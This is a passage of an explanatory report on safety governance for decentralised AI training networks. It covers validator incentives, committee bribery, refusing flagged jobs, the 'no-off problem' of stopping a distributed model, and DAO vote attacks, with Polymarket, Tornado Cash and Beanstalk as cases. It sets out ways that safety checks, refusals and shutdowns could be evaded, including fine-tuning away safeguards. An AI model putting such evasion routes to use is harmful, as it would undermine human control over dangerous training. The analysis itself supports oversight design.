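Raising Ben's stake to 3,000 tokens would not make him cheat less. He would still cheat on one job in five, because that rate depends only on Chen's costs and bounty. Chen would check less often, at one job in 62, so slightly more fraud would get through. Raising the bounty to 400 tokens would cut cheating to one job in 100, but the bounty would then exceed Ben's original stake, so somebody else would have to fund it. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) notes that opML, a system for checking AI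 calculations on a blockchain, settles into this kind of mix of cheating and checking.

### Validators who check less than they should

A validator can also do only some of the required checks. Zhao and colleagues calculated what one of five validators would earn by checking fewer than the required 50 of 1,000 stages. They assumed that the other four were honest, that a majority vote decided the validators' pay, and that contributors who cheated skipped a tenth of the stages. When no contributors cheated, the fifth validator did best by checking nothing. Even when many cheated, 20 to 30 checks were enough to catch most of them.

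Twenty random checks catch such a cheat about 88% of the time and 50 checks do so 99.5% of the time, so the last 30 add little to a validator's earnings. Those 30 checks matter much more for detecting brief sabotage. If a contributor tampers with 1% of the stages, doing 20 checks instead of 50 cuts the chance of finding a tampered stage from about 40% to 18%.

### Planting errors for validators to find

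Truebit, a system for checking long calculations on a blockchain, sometimes orders the party doing a calculation to submit a wrong answer, so that validators always have something to find. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) sets the rate at about one in a thousand tasks. Validators can't predict which tasks contain a planted error, and whoever reports one wins a jackpot. The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find nothing, so if a check costs $50, the jackpot must be at least $50,000. The size of the jackpot therefore limits how large a calculation the system can check safely.

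It is harder to plant errors in training. A fake that consists mostly of honest training wastes a lot of computation, while a validator can spot one that is mostly nonsense by checking a single stage. Zhao and colleagues therefore hide harmless variations, called flags, inside every real job:

1. Each stage has three possible random seeds, one normal and two alternatives. All three produce valid training.
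2. Ben uses the alternative seeds in a secret selection of stages (a fifth of them in the experiments) and commits to the list.
3. Chen replays a random sample of stages. He tries the normal seed first and, if the result doesn't match, one of the alternatives.
4. Chen commits to a report of which seed Ben used at each stage, and Ben then reveals his list. Chen earns a reward for each flag he found and pays a fine for each one he missed.

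With only one alternative seed, Chen could report a flag whenever the normal seed failed, without a second replay. With two, he would have to guess which one Ben used. But if Chen tries one alternative and it fails, he assumes that Ben used the other, so Ben has a 50% chance of getting away with a faked stage that he lists as a flag. Cao and colleagues point out that Ben can't do this for every stage, because the network fixes the share of flags in advance and too many would look suspicious.

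If replaying a stage costs $50 and a fifth of the stages are flagged, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires a reward of more than $550 per flag. Chen then earns an average of at least $110 for each stage he checks and spends about $60. If he reports every stage as normal without checking, he loses an average of $220 per stage in fines. At these rewards, the proof covers networks where up to about 3% of contributors cheat.

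When Chen's report contradicts Ben's list, either of them could be lying, so the scheme accepts the majority verdict of five validators. If one of the five is colluding with Ben, validators must check 60% more stages to deter him than if none were. If two are colluding, validators must check four times as many, and if three are, those three can approve anything. Ben could also tell a colluding validator where the flags are.

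Other designs require validators to submit their own calculations instead of a verdict. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), several parties must each submit an answer to the same task. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking AI models' answers in which each validator commits to its own calculated values before it learns which ones it must reveal. To apply this to training, the network would have to hide Ben's end-of-interval weights until Chen had committed to his own result, because otherwise Chen could copy them.

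### Comparing validators with each other

Zhao, Chen and Zhou propose paying validators by comparing their reports, a method known as peer prediction. The method is meant for cases where nobody can check the truth directly. Their scheme keeps the flags and pays more when two validators agree on something rare, because validators paid simply for agreeing could all report "normal".

In their worked example, half of all stages carry flags, and each validator checks a random half of the stages. The table shows some of the payments to Chen, in multiples of the cost of replaying one stage:

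| Chen reports | Other validator reports "normal" | Other validator reports "flag A" | Other validator reports "cheating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | +2.1 | −7.2 | −1.1 |
| "Flag A" | −1.5 | +6.5 | −1.2 |
| "Cheating" | −2.2 | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Suppose Chen reports "normal" without looking. An honest partner reports "normal" three-quarters of the time and a flag otherwise, so Chen can expect

0.75 × 2.1 − 0.25 × 7.2 ≈ −0.2

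Honest checking earns him about 0.3 after costs. It remains his best choice as long as the share of dishonest work stays below 4.5%.

This assumes the other validators are honest. If all of them report "normal" without checking, each earns 2.1, more than seven times the profit from honest work, and no validator gains by being the only one to check. A network could expose them by comparing their reports with Ben's list of flags, but the payments in the table depend only on the reports.

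With these payments, the guarantee also applies only if at most about 1.4% of the other validators are malicious, which is less than one person in a committee of five. Validators who share their findings can also gain by all filing the same report. Zhao, Chen and Zhou regard this as fairly harmless, because at least one of the validators did the check.

### Committees and copied scores

A simpler approach is to let a committee vote and assume that most of its members are honest. Alves and colleagues assume that honest validators control at least two-thirds of the validator stake in EigenAI. Their committees' task is easy because members only have to say whether two outputs are identical.

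Drawing committee members at random makes a corrupt majority less likely. If 20% of validators are corrupt, a committee of five has a corrupt majority about 5.8% of the time, and a committee of 21 has one about 0.1% of the time. The larger committee also does more than four times as much replaying.

A rule that rewards validators for agreeing with the majority also tempts them to copy the majority's scores instead of testing contributors' work themselves. This has been a problem on Bittensor, where Yuma Consensus penalises validators who score contributors well above the majority. On subnets that publish scores immediately, a validator can copy the latest consensus, skip the testing and earn about as much as an honest validator, or sometimes more. Bittensor's countermeasure, commit-reveal, keeps new scores encrypted for a period that the subnet's owner chooses, so copiers have only old scores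 to work from.

The delay helps only if scores change. If Dara keeps earning 80% of the pay and Emil 20%, copying last week's scores works as well as copying today's. Safety verdicts would be especially easy to guess, because "safe" would nearly always win the vote.

### The price of a majority

Someone who gains from a false verdict can also buy votes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how much stake a vote needs to prevent this. If an attacker must control a share α of the voting stake and would gain π from a false result, the total stake W behind the vote must satisfy

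W ≥ π / α

If corrupting a vote would yield $10 million and the threshold is 65%, the voters need at least $15.4 million at stake. If the same deposits back several votes at once, they must cover the combined gain from corrupting all of them.

Protection against bribery depends on the committee's stake, not the whole network's. If a committee has five validators with $1 million each at stake, a saboteur who expects to gain $10 million could compensate a majority of three for losing their stakes and still keep $7 million. Choosing the committee at the last moment makes its members harder to find, but the saboteur can still reach them by advertising the bribe publicly.

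A successful bribe may cost the briber nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described one such attack in 2015. Suppose voters earn 10 tokens for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises 11 tokens to anyone who votes "safe" if "dangerous" wins. A "safe" vote now earns 10 tokens if "safe" wins and 11 if it loses, so it always pays better than a "dangerous" vote. Everyone votes "safe", "safe" wins, and the briber owes nothing. Sealed votes don't prevent this if the network opens them afterwards, because voters can then prove how they voted.

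Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) proved in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that a suitably designed blockchain can make an attack expensive without also destroying the value of honest people's tokens. This requires that messages arrive on time, stakeholders stay online and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. If message delays have no known limit, no design can guarantee this result against an attacker with a third of the resources. The proofs concern attacks that create conflicting records on a blockchain, which the attacker's own signatures can expose, whereas a committee that approves a dangerous dataset leaves no such evidence.

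### A vote that went wrong

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses token votes to settle disputes about what happened. When a bet ends, someone proposes an outcome to UMA, a separate network, and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it, in which case holders of UMA's token vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and UMA slashes those who vote incorrectly.

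In March 2025, a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. On March 24 and 25, the market's implied chance of a deal jumped from 9% to 100%, although the two countries had not reached one. Somebody had proposed resolving the market as "yes", and after a challenge, token holders voted to uphold the proposal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder cast a substantial number of the "yes" votes. Polymarket said the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure. CoinGlass' *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* reports that Polymarket called the event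 "unprecedented".

Many users suspected manipulation, but the motive is unclear. The market's biggest winner made about $55,000. The holder whom users blamed had more than 1.3 million UMA tokens, worth over $2 million, so a 3% fall in their price would have cost the holder more than that. The vote could also have been a mistake.

Liu and colleagues explain that under UMA's rules the winning vote defines the correct answer, so UMA had no basis for slashing the people who voted "yes". Instead, those who correctly voted "no" risked losing tokens. Liu and colleagues also examined 3,029 disputed markets and found 24 in which the possible gain from a false result was greater than the stake needed to control the vote.

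A few holders control much of that stake. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result. It also warns that a successful attack could lower the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

UMA and Polymarket responded mainly by trying to prevent mistakes. In May 2025, UMA began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications of its rules in the voting app. In August, its token holders approved a contract that lets Polymarket accept proposed outcomes only from a list of approved proposers, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports. To join the list, a proposer needed at least five proposals in six months and an accuracy of 95%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) says the list grew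 from 37 addresses in September to 177 in November. In the list's first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August.

This makes a premature "yes" less likely to reach a vote. But anyone can still challenge a proposal, and the same token holders still have the final say. The new list also gives more power to a central organisation. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says that Risk Labs, which develops UMA, manages the list at its own discretion.

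### Can a committee judge danger?

The remedies for lazy validators work less well on questions that are difficult to judge. Anyone could look up whether Ukraine had signed a deal, but it is harder to say whether Ana's dataset is dangerous.

A network can test validators with planted errors only if it knows the right answers. It could mix datasets labelled by experts into the validators' work, which would expose validators who approve everything unread. But experts can be confident only about clear cases, so these tests would be a poor measure of a validator's judgment on borderline ones.

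Peer prediction and majority votes don't need a known answer, but they can punish somebody for knowing more than the others. Suppose Chen is a virologist who recognises a dangerous method that most voters would miss. He earns 10 tokens for voting with the majority and loses 30 for voting against it, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will say "safe". His expected earnings are:

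- voting "dangerous": 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22
- voting "safe": 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Larger committees don't necessarily solve this. Huang and colleagues say that TRUST, their paid voting system, works with up to 30% malicious participants. If honest voters err 30% of the time, as in their worked example, and do so independently, a majority of five would be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 97%. But if none of the voters knows any virology, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't help.

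EigenLayer's developers use the term "intersubjective" for faults that software can't prove but that all reasonable, active observers would recognise. ChainCatcher gives the examples of a wrong asset price, missing data and a malfunctioning AI service. EigenCloud calls a fault objective if anyone can verify it on the blockchain, as with two conflicting signatures.

EigenLayer lets the wider community overrule a corrupt majority. If most of the operators behind a service lie, anyone can create a rival version (a fork) of the EIGEN token in which the liars' stake no longer exists. As Coinlive explains, the version that most people support becomes the legitimate one. A saboteur would therefore have to persuade the token's users as well as bribe a committee. When EigenLayer announced the token, CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) ran a headline calling this process, known as intersubjective forking,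 "objectively not done". A later EigenCloud white paper still relies on the token's "forkability".

A dataset full of working instructions for a biological weapon would probably count as an intersubjective fault, but a collection of ordinary virology papers might not, because reasonable experts disagree about where the danger begins. The public would also need to see the data to judge a dispute, and publishing dangerous instructions could do more harm than the training job.

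Liu and colleagues propose a trusted reviewer instead. Token holders vote first, and anyone who thinks they got it wrong can post a bond and appeal. The reviewer can then slash those who voted for a false answer. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, a reward of about $120 attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that the available stake could secure. That figure assumes a person can check the answer in about five minutes, but an expert might need days to assess a large dataset. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous questions, because nobody can say which voters should be slashed when there is no single right answer.

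Their reviewer punishes voters but doesn't reverse the result. This can work for bets, because the slashed stake can compensate the losers, but money can't undo the release of a dangerous model. A network judging datasets would have to finish any appeal before Ben started training. It could pay reviewers a fixed fee and slash them only for misconduct it could prove, such as taking a bribe, so that an expert could disagree with the majority without losing money. A fixed fee would again tempt reviewers to approve everything unread, but the network could use datasets with known answers to catch those who did.

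## Can a network refuse flagged workloads?

Suppose the reviewers decide that Ana's dataset is dangerous. Their decision has no effect if another contributor takes the job anyway, so refusal works only if someone recognises the forbidden job, the flag reaches the contributors, and nearly all of them turn the work down. Ethereum provides evidence about the last two steps. The people who run it faced a similar choice in 2022, when the United States sanctioned a program on that blockchain.

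### What a contributor can see

In the whole-job setting, Ben can usually run a filter on all of Ana's documents himself. In a shared run, he has the whole model and can test it as it improves, but he may see only his own share of the data.

If the network splits the model's layers among contributors, some of them may never see the training text. The contributor with the first layers receives the text, and the one with the last layers compares the model's predictions with the right answers. Those in between receive long lists of numbers, transform them and pass them on. To learn what the text was about, they would have to decode those numbers, whose meaning shifts as the model trains.

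He can still estimate how large the job is. Suppose the model has 40 equal parts, Ben's part has 250 million parameters, and he has processed a trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the whole run has taken about

40 × 6 × (250 × 10⁶) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

If ten machines hold copies of Ben's part of the model and share the work, he sees only a tenth of the tokens, so he has to know about the copies to estimate the run's size correctly. With that information, he could help enforce a limit on size. To enforce a rule about content, he needs a flag from somebody who has seen the data, such as the validators who ran the filter.

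### What cloud companies know about their customers

Cloud companies also rent chips to customers whose code and data they normally don't inspect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the type of hardware and the hours of use show whether a customer could have run a particular workload, such as pre-training above a certain size. To find out more, a company could train a classifier on technical measurements, ask customers to declare what they are running, and investigate when the classifier's result is uncertain.

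According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

Every job on a training network is a training job, so the network would need a classifier that recognises dangerous ones, which is harder than recognising training. Even an accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous jobs were rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of dangerous jobs and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. The network would therefore have to review flagged jobs before telling anyone to refuse them.

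Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a company would verify a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. The company would also add up the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the data or code. A 2023 US executive order required identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but a new order revoked it in January 2025.

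A customer can avoid these checks by spreading a workload over several accounts, companies and clusters, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem. Efficient training methods make this easier. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for traffic between clusters that reveals a divided workload, but the companies would have to share information. The traffic can also be sparse, and a customer could make it sparser by synchronising less often.

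A token network has an advantage in detecting split training runs because every job goes through the same ledger. Suppose the network reviews any account that buys more than 50,000 chip-hours. A buyer could get 200,000 without a review by buying 20,000 through each of ten accounts. But if each job starts from the previous job's final weights, the matching fingerprints of those weights on the ledger will reveal the connection. The buyer could prevent the match by changing a single weight between jobs. The network could respond by accepting only starting models that come with their own training record, as Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning scheme requires, but that would also exclude most existing open models, which have no such record.

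### How Ethereum responded to sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying it had helped launder more than $7 billion. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. The developers had given up the power to change the contracts, so nobody could switch them off. But people could still refuse to put Tornado Cash transactions into Ethereum's blocks.

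This was a much easier test than refusing flagged training runs would be, because the Treasury published the forbidden addresses and anyone assembling a block could see which transactions involved them.

From September 2022, most Ethereum blocks passed through three kinds of participants. Builders choose the transactions, relays pass on the finished blocks, and the validator whose turn it is usually picks the highest bid without seeing the contents. Any of them can filter transactions, so estimates of how much was filtered depend on whom researchers counted. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) and *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) looked at which transactions the blocks contained. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) and the monitoring site MEV Watch instead classified each block by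 the policy of the relay that delivered it.

| Period | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2022 | All blocks made by parties that filtered (Wahrstätter and colleagues) | 46% |
| November 2022 | Blocks from filtering relays (The Block) | About 80% |
| May 2023 | Blocks from filtering relays (The Block) | 27% |
| Late August 2023 | Blocks by builders who stopped including Tornado Cash (Brownworth and colleagues) | 89% |
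| Most recent | Deliveries through filtering relays (MEV Watch) | About 39% |

The first figure is much lower than the second partly because it averages two months in which the use of relays was growing. Between November and May, many validators switched to relays that didn't filter. On August 17, 2023, a US court upheld the sanctions, and within about two weeks several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. After that, Titan Builder included nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions in the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues attributed to major builders. CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* (2023) found that four of the five biggest builders were excluding sanctioned transactions that December.

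Filtering relays still let through a few sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that 0.21% of blocks from Flashbots, the largest filtering relay, contained sanctioned transactions, compared with more than 14% from Manifold, which didn't filter. Most failures came when the list changed. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) found that after the Treasury added addresses on November 8, 2022, every filtering relay let through some transactions involving them. A training network would have to distribute its flags faster, or contributors could start a job before learning that they should refuse it.

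### Delayed but not stopped

Ethereum continued to process the sanctioned transactions, but more slowly. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that in November 2022, Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 29.3 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds for other transactions in the same blocks with similar fees.

A simple model gives a similar result. Ethereum makes a block about every 12 seconds. If a share s of blocks exclude a transaction, its average extra wait is

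12 × s / (1 − s) seconds

The added wait is 10 seconds if 46% of blocks exclude the transaction, 48 seconds at 80%, and 97 seconds at 89%. The measured difference of 20.6 seconds corresponds to about 63%, between the two estimates for that autumn. Even if 99% of blocks excluded a transaction, it would get through in about 20 minutes.

Wahrstätter and colleagues showed that validators can keep a forbidden transaction off the blockchain completely if more than half of them refuse to build on any block that contains it. No such majority formed on Ethereum.

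The sanctions drove users away. Deposits and withdrawals fell by 72%, according to Brownworth and colleagues. The drop probably had little to do with a wait of some seconds, because Tornado Cash's website also went offline, some exchanges blocked its users, and Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC held in the contracts. The sanctions worked best on companies that the US government could identify. Even so, the amount of ether in all but the largest pools later exceeded its earlier average.

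The builders and validators who kept processing the transactions don't seem to have done it for money. Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions carried lower priority fees than other blocks, and concluded that the motive was philosophical. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) found signs that users of sanctioned addresses offered higher fees. But a block's value was a poor predictor of whether it contained a sanctioned transaction, and the relay's identity was among the best predictors. Some contributors to a training network might likewise accept flagged jobs because they believe a network should serve everyone, and a penalty calculated from profits may not deter them.

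On November 26, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority in sanctioning Tornado Cash's unalterable smart contracts, because they are not property that it may block (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The law firm Sidley (2024) notes that the ruling binds only one federal circuit and that the sanctions on Tornado Cash's alterable contracts survived. The Treasury nevertheless removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to a Texas court. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked activity until June 2025 and found that it had not recovered.

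If Ethereum had slashed the stakes of people who processed these transactions, it would have owed many of them a refund. A training network that slashes contributors for taking flagged jobs would need a way to repay them when a flag turns out to be wrong.

The network would also struggle to reward people for refusing. ethPandaOps' *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (2026) examined almost 24 million cases in which a block could have included a well-paid, publicly visible transaction. In about 3% of them, the block left the transaction out and the next block included it. The builder may have excluded the transaction deliberately or received it too late. After adjusting for differences between builders, ethPandaOps found no validator company that persistently left out more than expected. Similarly, a contributor who turns down Ana's job may be refusing on principle or may be busy. Acceptance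 is easier to prove, because the network records whom it paid.

### Why refusal could matter more for training

The same share of refusals hinders a large training run more than an Ethereum transaction, because the run needs many chips for weeks, while the transaction needs one willing builder for a few seconds. Suppose a run would occupy a whole network for 30 days. If contributors with 80% of the chips refuse, the run would take 150 days on the remaining chips. If those with 99% refuse, it would take more than eight years.

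But refusal works only against jobs that need much of the network. A customer who needs 1% of its chips could still finish on time if the owners of the other 99% refused, as long as the remaining 1% were free. Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards takes so little computation that one willing owner is enough.

Large runs also need suitable hardware, which few people own. If 90% of the 70 or so participants in Covenant-72B's run had refused, about seven would have remained. The network used updates from more than twice that many in an average round. The run could have continued, but more slowly or with less data in each round.

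Training runs also last long enough for contributors to respond to a late flag. Ethereum normally makes a transaction final within 15 minutes, so a flag that arrives the next day is too late to block it. If a 30-day training run is flagged on day 20, contributors can still decide to leave. In a run like Covenant-72B's, however, each of them would already have a copy of the partly trained model, and the most determined could continue training it elsewhere.

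Finally, a token network can withhold payment for flagged work. Ethereum paid validators for blocks with Tornado Cash transactions as it did for any others, though a majority of validators could have rejected those blocks. On a training network, a majority of validators could similarly refuse to approve payment to anyone who worked on a flagged job. The customer might then pay contributors privately, but without the contract that guarantees payment for completed work.

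### Can anyone stop a decentralised run?

Contributors who have already invested in a model may be harder to persuade. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes networks where contributors train a model together and each own a share of it. A few people can shut down a data centre by cutting its power, but a model on such a network keeps running until enough contributors withdraw at about the same time that the remaining machines can't hold it. If the model is profitable, contributors lose income by leaving, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long, who works at the decentralised-training company Pluralis Research, considers this "no-off problem" the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

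The verification methods that let a network enforce a safety rule could also protect a dangerous run on a network without one. If a network relies on deposits and random checks, outsiders who fear a dangerous run could join repeatedly, submit bad updates and accept the loss of their deposits. Long sees this as a possible emergency brake. It would fail if the network could check every update perfectly and with little overhead, and outsiders might then have to disrupt the physical communication links instead.

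Long still expects decentralisation to reduce risk overall, partly because everyone could inspect the data and training method, which would make hidden sabotage easier to find. That is true only if the network publishes both, but contributors to Bittensor's Teutonic competition kept their data private.

Another argument is that companies would have less reason to race each other if a shared network had more computing power than any of them. Long cites Bitcoin mining as evidence that payments can attract that much hardware. Mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 Nvidia chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use about 0.24 gigawatts. But Bitcoin's specialised mining chips can't train language models, and Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will reach frontier scale this decade.

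Kryś and colleagues worry more about losing control. They point out that even when a company publishes a model's weights, running it at scale usually takes large clusters of specialised chips, where governments can still intervene. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that option for both training and use. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but suggest that governments may not need to act if it stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

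To prevent misuse, Long proposes that no participant should ever hold the full weights. Each contributor would store part of the model, and customers could use it only through the network. Extracting a working copy should take any group more computing power than training the model from scratch. Nobody could then fine-tune a private copy to remove its safeguards. Long's 2024 paper left the technical design to later work.

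If this worked, it would make refusal much stronger, because a network that stopped serving a dangerous model would leave nobody with a copy. But the copies that keep the model running when machines drop out also give thieves more chances. Suppose a finished model has 40 parts, with each part on eight randomly chosen machines. Someone who secretly controls a share q of the machines holds at least one copy of every part with probability

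(1 − (1 − q)⁸)⁴⁰

That is about one in six billion if q is 10%, but 51% if q is 40%. If the network keeps transferring parts between machines, even a small group could eventually collect them all. To meet Long's standard, a design would have to prevent this, perhaps by making parts from different machines incompatible.

Splitting the weights also makes refusal harder, because contributors who can't assemble the model can't test it themselves and have to trust someone else's warning that it is dangerous.

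### Would the job go elsewhere?

If one network refuses a job, the customer can try another, or copy the first network's software and remove the rule. The shortage of suitable chips would stop the customer only if most chip owners refused flagged work on every network. Suppose a rival network pays owners $10 an hour more, about a fifth extra, for a machine like those used for Covenant-72B. For 20 machines over 30 days, the extra pay would be $144,000, a small sum for a customer who expects to gain $10 million from a dangerous model. The first network could forbid its contributors to take flagged jobs elsewhere, but it couldn't tell whether an anonymous contributor had done so.

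A valuable shared model would give customers a better reason to stay. If the model existed only inside the network, a customer whose fine-tuning job the network refused would have to find or train a replacement. For this to work, the network would have to keep the weights secret, and the model would have to be better than the ones people can download. Covenant-72B met neither condition, since all its contributors had the weights and it was only about as capable as a model from 2023.

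The law can apply to identifiable chip owners on every network at once. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful because decentralised training still needs large amounts of computing power. The newest US rule also covers remote access. Since November 19, 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Such data centres had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without importing them.

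This creates a problem for data centre owners who sell spare capacity through a network with anonymous customers, because they can't tell whether they are serving a Chinese company. A cautious owner would either stay off the network or insist that it identify its customers. Someone with a graphics card at home is less likely to worry about a rule for data centres. A customer might also spread a job over many data centres so that none of them supplied a significant amount of computing power, and the owners would notice only if they compared records.

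The rule concerns who the customer is and where the company is based, so it wouldn't stop an American customer from training a dangerous model. Still, the same customer checks could support a safety rule. The network could let contributors stay anonymous while requiring customers to prove their identity before submitting large jobs. Ana could no longer return under a new name after a refusal, although she could pay somebody else to submit the job. Keeping her identity off the public ledger would require trusting some organisation to check and store it.

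## Who sets the rules, and what happens when token holders vote?

A rule against flagged jobs or unfiltered data lasts only as long as the people who can change it want to keep it. In many blockchain projects, those people are the token holders, who vote on software changes and spending, usually with one vote per token. Such a project is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. AI training networks have held few such votes, so most of the evidence comes from DAOs that run lending, trading and other financial services.

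### From proposal to rule

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the governance software of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Suppose Dara wants her network to pay only for training on filtered data. In a typical DAO, she would go through these steps:

1. Dara submits a proposal, along with the code that would put it into effect. In 19 of the 48 DAOs, only people with enough votes can do this, and in another 13 only a chosen group can.
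2. A delay gives others time to read the proposal. Eleven DAOs wait between one and seven days, while eight have no delay.
3. Holders vote, or delegates vote for them. The proposal usually needs a majority and a quorum, which is a minimum number of votes.
4. A second delay gives people time to object or leave before the change takes effect.
5. A smart contract carries out the change automatically. Half of the DAOs instead vote off the blockchain and rely on a trusted group to carry out the result.

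Token networks often set stricter conditions for important changes. On Polkadot, a blockchain with a separate procedure for each type of decision, approving a change to the core software takes more support and more time than approving a small payment.

Some networks add an emergency council, a small group that can block a decision or act quickly without a vote. Others routinely require a council's consent. In November 2026, voters on the NEAR blockchain approved a plan to cut the maximum rate at which it issues new tokens from 2.5% to 1.6% a year. According to *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance* (Brooks, 2026), the plan still needed a Security Council to ratify it and validators to adopt it.

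For some decisions, the DAOs Lido and Frax let a trusted group make proposals that pass unless enough token holders object. This could suit a data filter that needs frequent updates, since experts could fix a gap without persuading thousands of people to vote.

### Why holders might vote against safety

The people who vote on a safety rule bear its cost, while most of its benefits go to people who hold no tokens. Suppose a network's tokens are worth $100 million, and Dara's filtering rule turns away enough customers to lower that value by $5 million. Repealing the rule would recover that $5 million but add a 1% chance that the network trains a model that does $2 billion of damage. If that happened, the tokens would lose 80% of their value.

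| | Gain from repeal | Expected loss from repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All token holders | $5 million | $0.8 million |
| A holder with 1% of the tokens | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Everyone else | None | $20 million |

Every holder who cares only about money votes to repeal the safety requirement, even though repeal does four times as much harm as good. Companies have the same incentive, but courts can make a company pay for the damage, while an anonymous holder can usually lose no more than their tokens.

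Some holders will vote for safety on principle, but a customer who wants a dangerous model can buy tokens, vote to repeal the safety rule and then sell the tokens. People can also profit from knowing about a vote in advance. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) cites work by Cong and colleagues, who found that people managing proposals trade on the information in them.

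### How votes have gone wrong

In the best-known failures, people gained control in different ways:

| Case | Source of control | Vote | Sum involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem, March 2020 | A large purchase, plus exchange customers' deposits | All 20 leading validators lost their seats | About a fifth of all Steem tokens | Opponents left and founded a rival blockchain |
| Build Finance, February 2022 | Bought tokens | Too few opponents voted | About $470,000 | The attacker kept the money |
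| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Borrowed tokens | More than two-thirds in favour | $182 million lost | The attacker kept $75–80 million |
| Tornado Cash, May 2023 | A misleading proposal | 1.2 million false votes, against about 700,000 real ones | About $2 million | The attacker gave control back |
| Compound, July 2024 | Large holdings and low turnout | 682,191 to 633,636 | $24 million | The winners withdrew after a deal |

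Beanstalk, which issued a digital dollar, let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day so that it could respond to emergencies. It counted the tokens people held when they voted. An attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used the money to get that majority, and repaid the loan within seconds. Owning a share of Beanstalk was supposed to give voters a reason to protect it, but the attacker held a share too briefly to have that reason.

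Build Finance's attacker didn't need a loan, because a majority of the votes cost little. The attacker won the right to issue new tokens, created more than a million and sold them at whatever price buyers would pay.

The Steem dispute began when the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company Steemit, which held about a fifth of the blockchain's tokens. Steem's validators froze those tokens because they feared he would take over. On March 2, 2020, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex used their customers' deposits to help vote those validators out. Token holders could vote for up to 30 candidates with the full weight of their tokens behind each, so the largest bloc filled all 20 leading seats. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes. In May, Steem's new validators confiscated about $5 million in tokens from 64 accounts, many belonging to opponents. A majority on a training network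 could similarly confiscate the stakes of validators who flagged training runs the majority favoured.

The Tornado Cash attacker described a proposal as almost the same as one that voters had already approved. The code contained an extra feature that let the attacker replace it after the vote, and nobody had the job of checking it. A misleading safety proposal could be even harder to spot, because voters reviewing a new version of a data filter would see millions of numbers, which are much harder to interpret than ordinary code.

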